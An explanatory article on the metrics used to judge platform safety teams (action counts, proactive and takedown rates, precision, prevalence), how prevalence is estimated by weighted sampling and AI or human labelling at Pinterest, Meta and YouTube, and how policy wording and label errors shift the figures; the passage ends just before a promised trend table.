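# How the Metrics Safety Teams Are Judged By Shape Which Harms They Reduce

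## What safety teams do and the numbers they are judged by

A company's safety team works to reduce harm from its product. Social platforms usually call this work "trust and safety" or "integrity", and it covers spam, fraud, hate speech, harassment, terrorist propaganda and the sexual exploitation of children. It differs from computer security in that the people doing the harm often post, comment and send messages much as the designers intended, without breaking into anything. AI companies have safety teams too. *An Introduction to Trust and Safety* (Stamos, 2026), the first lecture of a Stanford course, includes job advertisements from OpenAI and the chat platform Discord, both for someone to find and investigate abuse.

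Harm is hard to count directly, so companies judge these teams by indirect measures, such as how many posts they removed or how much of what users saw broke the rules. The same day's work can look excellent by one measure and like almost nothing by another, and a team with limited staff has a reason to prefer work that improves the number its managers watch.

### From policy to removal

A safety team's work begins with a written policy on what users may not post. The rest of the work depends on this policy, because "violating" content means content that breaks it. That includes some posts that are merely annoying and leaves out some that are harmful.

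The next steps are fairly similar across large platforms. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the British communications regulator wrote after discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, describes them. When a user uploads a post, software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any copies. Everything else goes live, typically within seconds. After that, platforms notice problems mainly through reports from users and flags from classifiers, which are programs that have learned from examples sorted by people to estimate how likely a new post is to break a particular rule.

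If the classifier's confidence score is high enough, the platform may remove the post automatically. Otherwise the post joins a queue for a human moderator, and it often stays visible while it waits. The moderator removes it or leaves it up, and the user who posted it can usually appeal a removal. A milder option is demotion, which leaves the post up but ranks it lower in people's feeds or keeps it out of recommendations. Platforms demote both posts that come close to breaking a rule and suspected violations that no moderator has looked at yet.

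Moderators never finish the queue, because after the user reports and confident flags there is a larger pile of less confident flags, and then a larger one after that. Someone therefore has to decide what they review first. Ofcom gives the example of two posts waiting for review. One is very probably vicious hate speech, and 100 users see it each hour. The other may be mildly harmful, though this is less certain, but it has gone viral and gets 10,000 views an hour. Reviewing the most likely violations first should produce the most removals, while reviewing the most-viewed posts first should protect the most viewers. No order is best on every measure, so a company chooses which harms to prioritize when it sets up the queue.

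Besides moderators, safety teams include policy writers, operations staff who run the moderation, engineers who build the classifiers and investigators who trace networks of abusers, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles*. It also lists data scientists, who work out how much violating content the platform carries and whether the rest of the team has reduced it. Their figures go to managers, and some are made public. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, regularly publishes enforcement statistics so that people inside and outside the company can "judge our performance", in the words of its *Sharing results*.

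Companies use these figures to guide their work. When Facebook first published its own in 2018, its head of analytics paraphrased a management maxim in *Hard Questions* (Schultz, 2018): "what you measure, you can improve." Harms that nobody measures, however, may not improve at all.

### The main metrics

The basic unit on a social platform is the *view*, or impression, which is one showing of one piece of content to one user. Under the counting rule in Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer.

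The *action count* is the number of posts removed, accounts banned or other enforcement steps taken in a period. It takes little extra work to collect because the moderation system already logs every action, so counts of this kind are usually among the first metrics a moderation operation sets up, according to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*. They also suit public statements, because the totals are large and easy to understand.

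The *proactive rate* is the percentage of the violating content a company acted on that the company found before a user reported it. Meta's *Proactive rate* reports rates of up to 99% for some kinds of violation. The denominator includes only content the company acted on, so violations that nobody found don't affect the rate.

Two other metrics describe how well enforcement separates violating posts from the rest. The *takedown rate*, also called recall, is the share of all violating content that the company removed. *Precision* is the share of the content acted on that broke the rules. A team can usually raise one by letting the other fall. If its classifiers remove posts on weaker evidence, they catch more violations but also remove more posts that broke no rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook at the end of the first half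 of 2026, so roughly one action in eleven was a mistake.

*Prevalence*, on a social platform, is the share of all views that go to violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, write it for a single day at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where they work, in a form equivalent to this:

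prevalence = Σ (C_j × Y_j) / Σ C_j

Here C_j is the number of views that post j received that day, and Y_j is 1 if the post breaks the policy in force that day and 0 otherwise. A violating post with a million views adds a million to the numerator, and one with no views adds nothing. Companies can't label every post, so they estimate prevalence from a sample.

Facebook compares the metric to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in air. The comparison is fair because the metric measures what people are exposed to, whatever the reason. It counts views of a post whether the post spread before anyone detected it or while it waited for review, a moderator wrongly passed it, or nobody noticed it at all.

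*Perceived reach* is the share of users who say in a survey that they encountered a given harm in a set period. An Instagram questionnaire in an appendix from the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, offered three answers to each question: "yes, within the last seven days", "yes, but longer ago" and "no". The share who choose the first answer is the perceived reach for that week. Respondents decide for themselves what counts as a bad experience, and no moderator checks their answers against the policy.

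These metrics differ in how much work they take and what they can show. Davy, a former data scientist on a safety team, separates operational metrics from evaluation metrics in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. A company can read operational metrics, such as action counts, straight off its own logs. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, takedown rate and prevalence, require someone to examine a sample of posts afresh and judge whether each decision was right. Davy argues that raw counts can't show whether moderation is any good, because a jump in removals might mean more abuse, better detection or more mistakes.

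Companies give prevalence special weight internally. YouTube publishes its version as the "violative view rate", which *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* calls "the primary metric used to measure our responsibility work". Pinterest uses prevalence to track goals. The Integrity Institute's *Meaningful Platform Transparency* rates prevalence the most useful metric inside a company, where it helps teams set goals and compare two versions of a product, but doubts that the public can do much with a figure like 0.02%.

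### One day on an invented platform

Take a platform with 100 million views in a day. On that day 1,000 posts break the rules, and between them they draw 100,000 views. The safety team removes 50 of the 1,000, and it found 48 of those 50 before any user reported them. The metrics follow directly:

- The action count is 50.
- The proactive rate is 48 out of 50, or 96%.
- The takedown rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
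- Prevalence is 100,000 out of 100 million, or 0.10%.

Precision is 100% in this example because every post the team removed broke the rules. Perceived reach is unknown until someone asks the users.

A prevalence of 0.10% is realistic. Meta's estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook was 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 and 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Making Social Media Safer Requires Meaningful Transparency* points out that an ordinary Instagram user can see thousands of items a month. Even at a prevalence of 0.10%, someone who sees 3,000 items would on average see three that break the rules.

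For the same day, the team could truthfully report either that it found 96% of the violating posts it removed before anyone complained about them, or that 95% of all violating posts stayed up.

Now suppose the team could rerun the day with one change, while total views stay at 100 million because other posts fill the gaps.

In step (a), the team improves a classifier and removes 500 more violating posts before anyone sees them. These are obscure posts that drew only five views each before the improvement, or 2,500 in all. The action count rises from 50 to 550, the proactive rate becomes 548 out of 550, or 99.6%, and the takedown rate rises from 5% to 55%. Prevalence barely changes, at 0.0975%, because violating posts still draw 97,500 views.

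The example generously assumes that the classifier makes no mistakes. At the 91% precision Meta reports for Facebook, a team would have to remove about 549 posts to catch 500 real violations, and the other 49 would not break the rules. A raw action count would include those 49 mistaken removals.

**Step (b)** slows the spread of a few posts. Ten of the violating posts went viral and drew 60,000 of the day's 100,000 violating views. This time the ranking software demotes them early, while they wait for review, and almost none of those views happen. Prevalence falls to 0.04%. The action count stays at 50, assuming that the platform doesn't count demotions (the examples of enforcement in Meta's *Content actioned* are removals, warning screens and disabled accounts). The proactive rate and the takedown rate don't change either. Facebook (2021) conceded that its own proactive rate leaves out whatever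 the company does to reduce the distribution of problematic content.

**In step (c), the team rewords the policy.** It narrows a definition so that 300 posts with 30,000 views between them no longer break the rules. None of the 50 removed posts was among them. Users see exactly the same posts as before, but violating views drop to 70,000 and prevalence to 0.07%. The takedown rate improves slightly, to 50 out of 700, or 7.1%, because fewer posts now count as violations.

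The third result follows from the formula, in which Y_j depends on the policy in force that day. A narrower rule lowers the figure at once, without the team building anything. Conversely, YouTube says that when it bans something new, its violative view rate may rise for a while until its systems catch up. The rewording may be honest, since perhaps the old rule caught jokes and news photographs and 0.10% had always overstated the problem. But someone who saw only the new figure could not tell whether the rule had been changed to correct that error or to improve the figure.

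| | Action count | Proactive rate | Takedown rate | Prevalence | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day as it was | 50 | 96% | 5% | 0.10% | – |
| (a) Remove 500 obscure posts | 550 | 99.6% | 55% | 0.0975% | 2,500 |
| (b) Demote ten viral posts | 50 | 96% | 5% | 0.04% | 60,000 |
| (c) Reword the policy | 50 | 96% | 7.1% | 0.07% | 0 |

Prevalence counts every view equally, though some views do more harm than others, so (b) may not be the best of the three. Schultz defined the harm of bad content as the number of views times the impact of each view, but admitted that Facebook could not quantify the impact and could only sort kinds of harm by severity. In the example, (b) prevents 24 times as many views as (a). If the ten viral posts were crude insults and the 500 obscure ones were advertisements from human traffickers, the advertisements could easily do more than 24 times the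 damage per view, and (a) would prevent more harm. TSPA makes a related point about trafficking, where offenders avoid attention and the number of views is a poor guide to the harm.

Judging the steps by perceived reach would give a different result again. Rewording the policy should not change perceived reach, since the survey covers what people saw, not what the policy said about it. The effect of (b) would depend on how the 60,000 views were spread. If 60,000 people saw one bad post each, many of them might have nothing to report after the demotion. If 600 people saw a hundred each, the survey result for the whole platform would hardly change, even if those 600 people were much better off.

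The steps also differ in difficulty. Step (a) requires engineers to retrain a classifier. Step (b) interferes with the fastest-spreading posts, which others in the company may welcome. Step (c) requires an afternoon and a document. Suppose the team has time for only one step before its next review, and its managers will look at only one column of the table. Which step would the team choose if that column were the action count? What if it were the proactive rate or the takedown rate? What if it were prevalence?

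## Estimating how often people see harmful content by sampling

The example in the previous section assumed that someone knew about all 1,000 violating posts, including the 950 that stayed up. A real safety team has logs of all 100 million views, but nobody has checked most of the viewed posts for violations. The team therefore estimates prevalence from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates support for a party.

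### From a sample of views to an estimate

The team decides which views count, samples some of them at random, and has someone label the posts. It then weights the results to represent the whole platform and estimates how far off the answer might be.

Platforms have to decide which views to count. YouTube counts a view whenever a person watches a video for any length of time, according to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that YouTube's owner, Google, commissioned from a statistician at MIT. YouTube's rate excludes spam and any livestreams that the channel doesn't later turn into ordinary videos. Facebook and Instagram sample only from the parts of their apps that supply more than 90% of views, and don't cover every language, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022).

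Companies also change what they count as a view. *YouTube to change how it counts video views* (Combs, 2026) reported that YouTube would start counting video views in a new way on 24 August 2026, and that many creators could expect higher totals. If a platform's safety metrics used a method that counted more views, and ordinary videos gained proportionally more than violating ones, prevalence would fall even if people saw the same videos. When YouTube changed the count for its short videos in March 2025, it avoided this problem by keeping the old method for its transparency reporting.

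The team then samples views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times likelier to enter the sample than a post seen once. Facebook calls this "a good thing" because harm comes from being seen. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) wrongly describes Facebook's prevalence as the number of violations divided by the total amount of content. If the invented platform showed people 10 million posts that day, its 1,000 violating posts would be 0.01% of the posts but would still get 0.10% of the views.

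Next, reviewers label the sampled posts. They make mistakes, which the next section covers, so assume for now that every label is right. Weighting is trivial if every view had the same chance of selection, because the violating share of the sample is the estimate. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the prevalence and n is the number of views in the sample.

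### Why rarity makes this expensive

Suppose the team labels 10,000 random views from the invented platform. At a prevalence of 0.10%, it should find about 10 violations, but it might find 5 or 16 by chance. If it finds 10, the formula gives an estimate of 0.10% plus or minus 0.06 percentage points.

That is too rough for judging the team's work. Step (b) in the earlier example demoted ten viral posts and cut prevalence from 0.10% to 0.04%. If the team compared a sample of 10,000 views from before the change with a sample of 10,000 from after it, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.07 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.06-point drop. The team could not reliably show that prevalence had fallen, even though it had prevented 60% of all violating views.

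To reduce the error to a tenth of the prevalence, the team would need about 384,000 labels. A pollster who wanted the same relative accuracy for a party with 50% support would need 384 people. The required sample is inversely proportional to prevalence, so at a prevalence of 0.01% the team would need 3.8 million labels, nearly all of them for posts that break no rules.

### Labelling more where violations are likely

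A team usually has some idea where the violations are, because its classifiers have already scored most posts. With stratified sampling, it sorts views into groups, or strata, by classifier score, samples each stratum at its own rate, and combines the results:

estimated prevalence = Σ (W_h × p_h)

Here W_h is stratum h's share of all views, which the team can count exactly from its logs, and p_h is the share of the views it labelled in that stratum that showed violating content. As long as every stratum gets some labels, the estimate is unbiased (right on average), and how the team divides the labels affects only the margin of error.

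The best division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its share of views times its standard deviation:

n_h = n × (W_h × S_h) / Σ (W_k × S_k), where S_h = √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

A stratum needs more labels if it is large or if its views are a mixture of violating and harmless. Barnett points out that if a stratum contained no violations, a single label would give the right answer. The team doesn't know the true rates in advance, so it uses results from earlier days to allocate the labels.

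Suppose the invented platform's classifier sorts the day's views into three strata, and the team has 10,000 labels to spend.

| Classifier score | Share of views | Violation rate | Labels | Violations expected in the sample | Views each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5% | 10% | 880 | 88 | 570 |
| Middle | 4.5% | 0.8% | 2,350 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Low | 95% | 0.0147% | 6,770 | 1 | 14,000 |

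The sample now contains about 108 violations, where a simple random sample would have had 10. The weighted strata contribute 0.050, 0.036 and 0.014 percentage points, for a total prevalence of 0.10%. Without weighting, the team would report 1.08%, more than ten times too high. The margin of error falls from 0.062 to 0.033 percentage points, as if the sample were 3.4 times larger.

Almost all of that gain comes from assigning more labels to the risky strata. If the team had used the same strata but divided the labels proportionally (50, 450 and 9,500), the margin would still be 0.060.

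In the low-score row, the team pays for 6,770 labels and finds one violation. Skipping that stratum would save two-thirds of the budget, but the team would then report a prevalence of 0.086% and leave out 14,000 violating views that its classifier had scored low. The same classifier probably helps decide which posts the team removes, so the metric would miss the same violations that enforcement misses.

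The error could also grow over time. Suppose spammers learn to write posts that the classifier scores as harmless, and half of the violating views in the high-score stratum move to the low-score one. True prevalence is still 0.10%, but the team that skips the low-score stratum would report a fall from 0.086% to about 0.061% and might mistake it for a real improvement.

The stratum is hard to measure even when it is included. On more than a third of days there would be no violations among the 6,770 labels, and on other days each violation found would add 0.014 points to the estimate. The team would have to combine many days of labels to see a change in the stratum.

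### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest goes further than a handful of strata and gives every post its own chance of selection. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, which had run daily for over a year, post j gets the sampling weight

w_j = C_j × (s_j^γ + ε)

where C_j is again the post's views that day and s_j is its risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. Pinterest sets it to 1, so that the weight is roughly views times risk score. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, and a post that has no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median. This way the sample still includes new posts and posts the classifier considers safe.

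A post's probability of selection on any one draw, p_j, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. After labelling, Pinterest corrects for the uneven probabilities with the *Hansen-Hurwitz ratio estimator*, in which the sums run over the sampled posts:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C_i × Y_i / p_i) / Σ (C_i / p_i)

Y_i is the post's label, 1 or 0 as before. Dividing by p_i gives more weight to posts that were unlikely to be chosen. When γ is 1 and ε is tiny, the view counts cancel and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1 divided by its score. A post with a score of 0.01 therefore counts fifty times as much as a post with a score of 0.5.

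The score helps determine which posts Pinterest labels but is never used as a label, so a bad classifier should make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues tested this on 300,000 artificial posts by making the scores progressively worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones. In the worst case, the interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

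On the real platform, weighting posts by risk score as well as views multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone for the same number of labels.

A higher γ finds more violations, but setting it too high makes the estimate less precise. In the simulation, with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. The sample contained so few low-score posts that each one had a very large weight, and a handful of them determined the estimate.

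Pinterest watches for this with the *effective sample size*:

ESS = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², where a_i = C_i / p_i

If all the weights a_i are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four. At γ = 4, the 10,000 simulated labels had an effective sample size of about 100.

This number describes how uneven the weights are and doesn't account for finding more violations. For the three strata above, it would be about 7,450, even though the sample was as precise as 34,000 random views. It also barely changed when Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores, even as the interval widened. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of violations in the sample.

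With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change in prevalence of 5 to 6.5%. If prevalence changed by that much from one week to the next, comparing the two weekly averages would reveal it 80% of the time. On the invented platform, a metric this sensitive would easily detect the demotion of the viral posts, which cut prevalence by 60%. It would probably miss the removal of 500 obscure posts in step (a), which cut prevalence by 2.5%.

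Dobi and colleagues call their formula for these detectable changes a best case because it treats each day's error as independent, and they check the results against past data. They also found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and shifts in what people post about move the daily figure more than sampling error does. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the variation from either of these two causes.

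Pinterest stores how the views of each post in its daily sample divide between, for instance, the home feed and search, or among countries. It can then run the same estimator on any of these segments without labelling more posts. A manager who sees the overall figure rise can look for the part of the product where it rose.

### A cheaper measure for experiments

Companies use A/B tests to decide on many product changes, showing different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. A safety team would like to know the prevalence of harmful content in each group, or "arm". Pinterest runs hundreds of these tests at once. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) calculate that at about 60,000 labels per arm per day, Pinterest would need on the order of a billion labels a year for each category of content.

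Their solution is to reuse the labels from the daily sample. They divide posts into buckets by classifier score and estimate once, for the whole platform, what share of the views in each bucket belongs to the category. For each arm they then need only the logs:

estimated prevalence in an arm = Σ (c_b × P_b)

Here c_b is the share of the arm's views that fall in bucket b, and P_b is the platform-wide rate for that bucket. The three strata from the earlier example can serve as buckets. If a new ranking system reduced the high-score share of views from 0.5% to 0.3% and the middle share from 4.5% to 4.0%, the prevalence estimate, which requires no new labels, would fall from 0.10% to about 0.076%.

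In roughly 300 comparisons with estimates from fresh labels, the substitute measure's 95% interval contained the labelled estimate 92% of the time. The labelled estimates also have sampling error, so even a perfect substitute's intervals would contain them somewhat less than 95% of the time. In a test that changed only a menu icon, neither method detected an effect, as expected.

The results were less reassuring in a test that filtered out posts with high scores. The cheaper measure got the direction right but overstated both improvements by about half. For one category, it showed a drop of 1.03 points, while fresh labels showed a drop of 0.70 points, from 3.61% to 2.91%. For the other, it showed a drop of 0.49 points, while the labels showed 0.31. Xu and colleagues write that the methods agree in sign and magnitude and that all the cheaper estimates lie within the intervals from fresh labels,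 but one of the four, at 0.87%, lies outside its interval of 0.91–1.11%.

The filter may have caused this. The measure assumes that a post with a given score is equally likely to belong to the category in both arms. If the filter removes high-scoring posts and similar posts with low scores take their place, the measure counts the removals in full but misses much of the replacement. A team that had to lower this number could filter on the score and get credit for more than it achieved. Xu and colleagues describe a related weakness, which is that the same score can mean different things in different parts of the platform. For example, a score from a classifier for AI-generated images can mean one thing for art and another for home decor.

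The method is most useful for small effects. In another test, a single round of labelling gave 3.83% in one arm and 3.67% in the other, a difference that could easily have been chance. The method's estimate, which could be computed every day, was consistently lower in the treatment arm, by about 4% on average. That is decent evidence of a real change, although an error in the bucket rates could also produce a difference in the same direction every day.

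### What Meta and YouTube publish

Few platforms publish prevalence. In 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* identified only three that did: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

Meta publishes a separate figure for each kind of violation. According to its 2022 report, Meta draws stratified or simple random samples of views, and at least two people review each sampled item, with a third to break ties. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated. Its opinion covers the calculations and the internal controls around them. The opinion expressly gives no assurance that Meta's reviewers identified violations correctly, and the firm did not examine the appendix that explains the sampling method.

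For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. For example, terrorist propaganda accounted for "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views in that quarter. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n views contains no violations, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so 6,000 views without a violation would be enough to support a limit of 0.05%. Such a limit is of little use for tracking progress, because the true rate could rise tenfold, from 0.004% to 0.04%, and the published figure might not change.

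*Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave Facebook's first published prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020, which is almost the same as the invented platform's. By the end of 2021 it was 0.02–0.03%. In the latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content rose to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, from 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10%. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events, which is plausible, so a team's number can get worse in a quarter when the team did nothing wrong.

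YouTube publishes one figure for all its rules except spam, so that figure isn't comparable with any of Meta's. When it first released this "violative view rate", YouTube (2021) put it at 0.16–0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% lower than three years earlier.

Barnett describes how YouTube estimates the share of views that go to violating videos. A classifier sorts videos into four strata by risk, with a fifth for videos that have no score, often because they were just uploaded. YouTube samples thousands of views a day, and trained reviewers judge whether the videos violate its policies. Each day it reallocates the sample among the strata based on violation rates from the previous 90 days. The quarterly figure is an average of the daily ones, weighted by each day's total views.

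To test the design, Barnett made up a population with a violation rate of 0.2% and applied YouTube's method to a day's sample of 4,000 views. The lowest-risk stratum contained 80% of the views and made up about half of the sample, while the highest-risk stratum contained 1% of the views and made up 6.4% of the sample. The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, so a single day's result would be about 0.2%, plus or minus 0.11 points. Averaging 91 days reduces the margin to about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 that YouTube reported for the first quarter of 2021, when its rate was 0.18%. Barnett also tried nine strata instead of five, which reduced the standard deviation by only 4%.

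He concluded that the method was "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", and the arithmetic supports him. But Google paid for the review, and he had no access to YouTube's data or code and did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. His verdict therefore covers only the sample's design and can't confirm the published rate. His conclusion gives that rate as "about 0.01%", which is actually the margin of error in his own table. He suggested that YouTube also try a window shorter than 90 days for its reallocation, since old rates may be a poor guide when things are changing quickly.

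YouTube's published interval has the same limitation. It accounts for random variation between samples but not for how well reviewers label the sample. A narrow interval shows that YouTube would get nearly the same number if it drew another sample and the same reviewers labelled it.

### What a share of views leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of prevalence would not show who saw the violating posts. Suppose the invented platform has a million users who see 100 posts each. Its 100,000 violating views could be spread over 100,000 people who saw one each, which is 10% of all users, or concentrated among 1,000 people who saw only violating posts that day. Prevalence is 0.10% in both cases. Dobi and colleagues propose a complementary metric, "user reach", the share of a day's active users who saw at least one violating post. A company could estimate it by sampling users first and then sampling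 views from each of them, but Dobi and colleagues leave the details to future work.

Prevalence also leaves out severity, as the earlier example of the traffickers' advertisements showed. Publishing it separately for each policy separates terrorist propaganda from nudity, but each figure still counts the worst violations of a policy the same as the mildest. Facebook has long accounted for severity in the order in which moderators review posts, which Schultz compares to triage in an emergency room. A team that rightly reviews the worst cases first may therefore get no credit for it in its prevalence figure.

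Prevalence is weakest as a metric for harm between two people. When an adult asks a child for sexual images in a private message, that message may be viewed only once. Even if the invented platform included private messages in its sample, a thousand such messages a day would add only 0.001 percentage points to prevalence, about a thirtieth of the margin of error in the stratified example.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. More than 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, including attempts to meet a child in person. These counts include only what Meta found and reported, so they don't measure how much it missed. But prevalence would be no substitute for them, and Meta gave no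 prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation in the 2021 figures that Ernst & Young examined.

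## How labelling and policy wording change the estimate

The sampling methods in the previous section give the right answer only if every sampled view gets the right label. But the *labeller*, the person or AI model that decides whether a sampled post breaks the policy, makes mistakes. These mistakes can change the prevalence estimate even when users see the same posts as before, as the policy rewording did in step (c) of the earlier example.

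### Why a small error rate can double the figure

Two numbers describe a labeller's mistakes. Its recall, r, is the share of violating views that it labels as violating. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of all other views that it wrongly labels as violating. Together they determine what the team will report:

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

The first term is the violations that the labeller caught, and the second is its false alarms.

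Suppose a labeller with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% checks all 100 million views on the invented platform. It catches 90,000 of the 100,000 violating views. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99.9 million, which is 99,900 views and more than half of the 189,900 it flags in total. The team would report a prevalence of 0.19% when the true figure is 0.10%.

The platform has 999 harmless views for every violating one, so a labeller that is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless views still produces about one false alarm per real violation. Dobi and colleagues show that missed violations lower the estimate by a fixed proportion of the true figure (here a tenth). They also show that the relative error from false positives is roughly the false-positive rate, f, divided by the true prevalence, so it grows without limit as violations become rarer.

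| True prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Measured prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 9.09% |
| 0.10% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.190% |
| 0.10% | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.150% |
| 0.10% | 0.9 | 0.05% | 0.140% |
| 0.04% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.136% |

The labeller with a recall of 0.5 is much worse than the one above it, yet its figure is closer to the truth because its missed violations and false alarms partly cancel. The last two rows are more troubling for anyone judging a safety team, because their reported figures are almost the same. In the bottom row, the team has prevented 60% of violating views by demoting the viral posts, as in step (b). In the row above, users see exactly what they saw before, and the labeller makes half as many false alarms.

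If the team knows r and f, it can work backwards with the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two researchers published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

For the invented platform this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.10%.

f is hard to estimate because measuring a rare mistake takes as large a sample as measuring a rare violation. If experts recheck 10,000 random harmless views, they should find about 10 false alarms, which gives an f of 0.1% plus or minus 0.06 percentage points. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected prevalence a margin of about 0.07 points. If the experts overestimated f at 0.2%, the corrected prevalence would be below zero.

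For this reason Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and monitors the error rates. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between AI and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric can detect. Dobi and colleagues add that experts usually find Pinterest's false positives to be borderline posts, so an inflated figure may still reflect something users dislike.

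### Pinterest's AI labeller

Pinterest used to measure prevalence by having three people label each sampled post and taking the majority view. It now uses a multimodal language model for most of this labelling. The model receives the post's image or video frames, its text and a policy prompt of about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level.

Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* that the change cut costs more than thirtyfold and produced labels ten times faster. Dobi and colleagues estimate the saving at about 95% per thousand labels, a twentyfold reduction. On either estimate, Pinterest can afford to measure daily, while human review allowed only monthly or quarterly measurement.

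Pinterest checks the model against a reference set of posts labelled by policy specialists. A program looks for candidates unlike those already in the set, so the specialists spend their time on unfamiliar material. Pinterest does not change a version of the set after publishing it, and each label belongs to a particular version of the policy.

Pinterest tests the model on the newest posts in the set, where a drop in quality suggests that users have started posting things the model doesn't understand. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old, unchanged version of the set, so a different score would point to a technical fault.

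The reference set also catches a mistake that comparing labellers with each other would miss. Reviewers who have all misunderstood a rule in the same way will agree perfectly and all be wrong. Meta's method of using two reviewers and a tie-breaker, for instance, resolves disagreements but can't reveal a shared misunderstanding. Raw agreement is also a poor guide when violations are rare, since two people who each flagged 0.1% of views at random would agree 99.8% of the time. Pinterest therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

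κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement. The two random reviewers would score about zero.

Tian and colleagues compared several models with a single non-expert reviewer on a reference set for adult content. The share of posts a model labelled as violating depended on its prompt. With a prompt designed to minimize false positives, GPT-5 labelled 6 percentage points fewer posts as violating than the human did. With a "balanced" prompt, it labelled 15 points more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its own balanced prompt, labelled 37 points more. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models are on par with one non-expert. That is a fair description of GPT-5 with the balanced prompt, which was slightly more accurate than the human, but it overstates the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 7 to 11 points less accurate. Pinterest's production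 systems combine several labellers, so these results don't describe its actual prevalence figures.

Error rates from this test also shouldn't go into the formula above. Violations make up roughly half of the reference set, and Pinterest deliberately fills it with unusual and difficult cases. A model that often misjudges those may do very well on ordinary posts, such as recipes and sofas. To learn how the model performs on real views, Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Those posts come from the same weighted sample as the prevalence estimate, so the resulting error rates also give more weight to mistakes about popular posts than obscure ones.

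For each daily run, Pinterest stores the sampled posts, their weights and labels, and the versions of the policy, prompt and model. An analyst who sees a sudden shift in the estimate can then check whether any of these changed that day.

### Documented changes at Meta and YouTube

Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* is a public log of changes to the company's enforcement statistics. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* compares the procedure behind the log to the practice of large statistical agencies. Many of the entries concern bugs and bookkeeping. One raises the reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07% without giving a reason.

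The log's newest entry dates from August 2024, and Meta has announced more important changes in its periodic reports. In the second quarter of 2024 it trained its labellers to recognize violations better, and the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the amount of this content on the platform had not increased. A year later the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram also rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the rise to better measurement and reports "no actual increase in views of the violating content".

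In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributes rises in the figures for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook, mainly to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. In the last quarter of 2025, Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta again attributed to training and workflow. If the new labels are better, the earlier figures were too low, and nobody outside the company could have known.

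These changes make long trends very hard to read. Here is Facebook's figure for violent and graphic content, starting from the baseline in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025):

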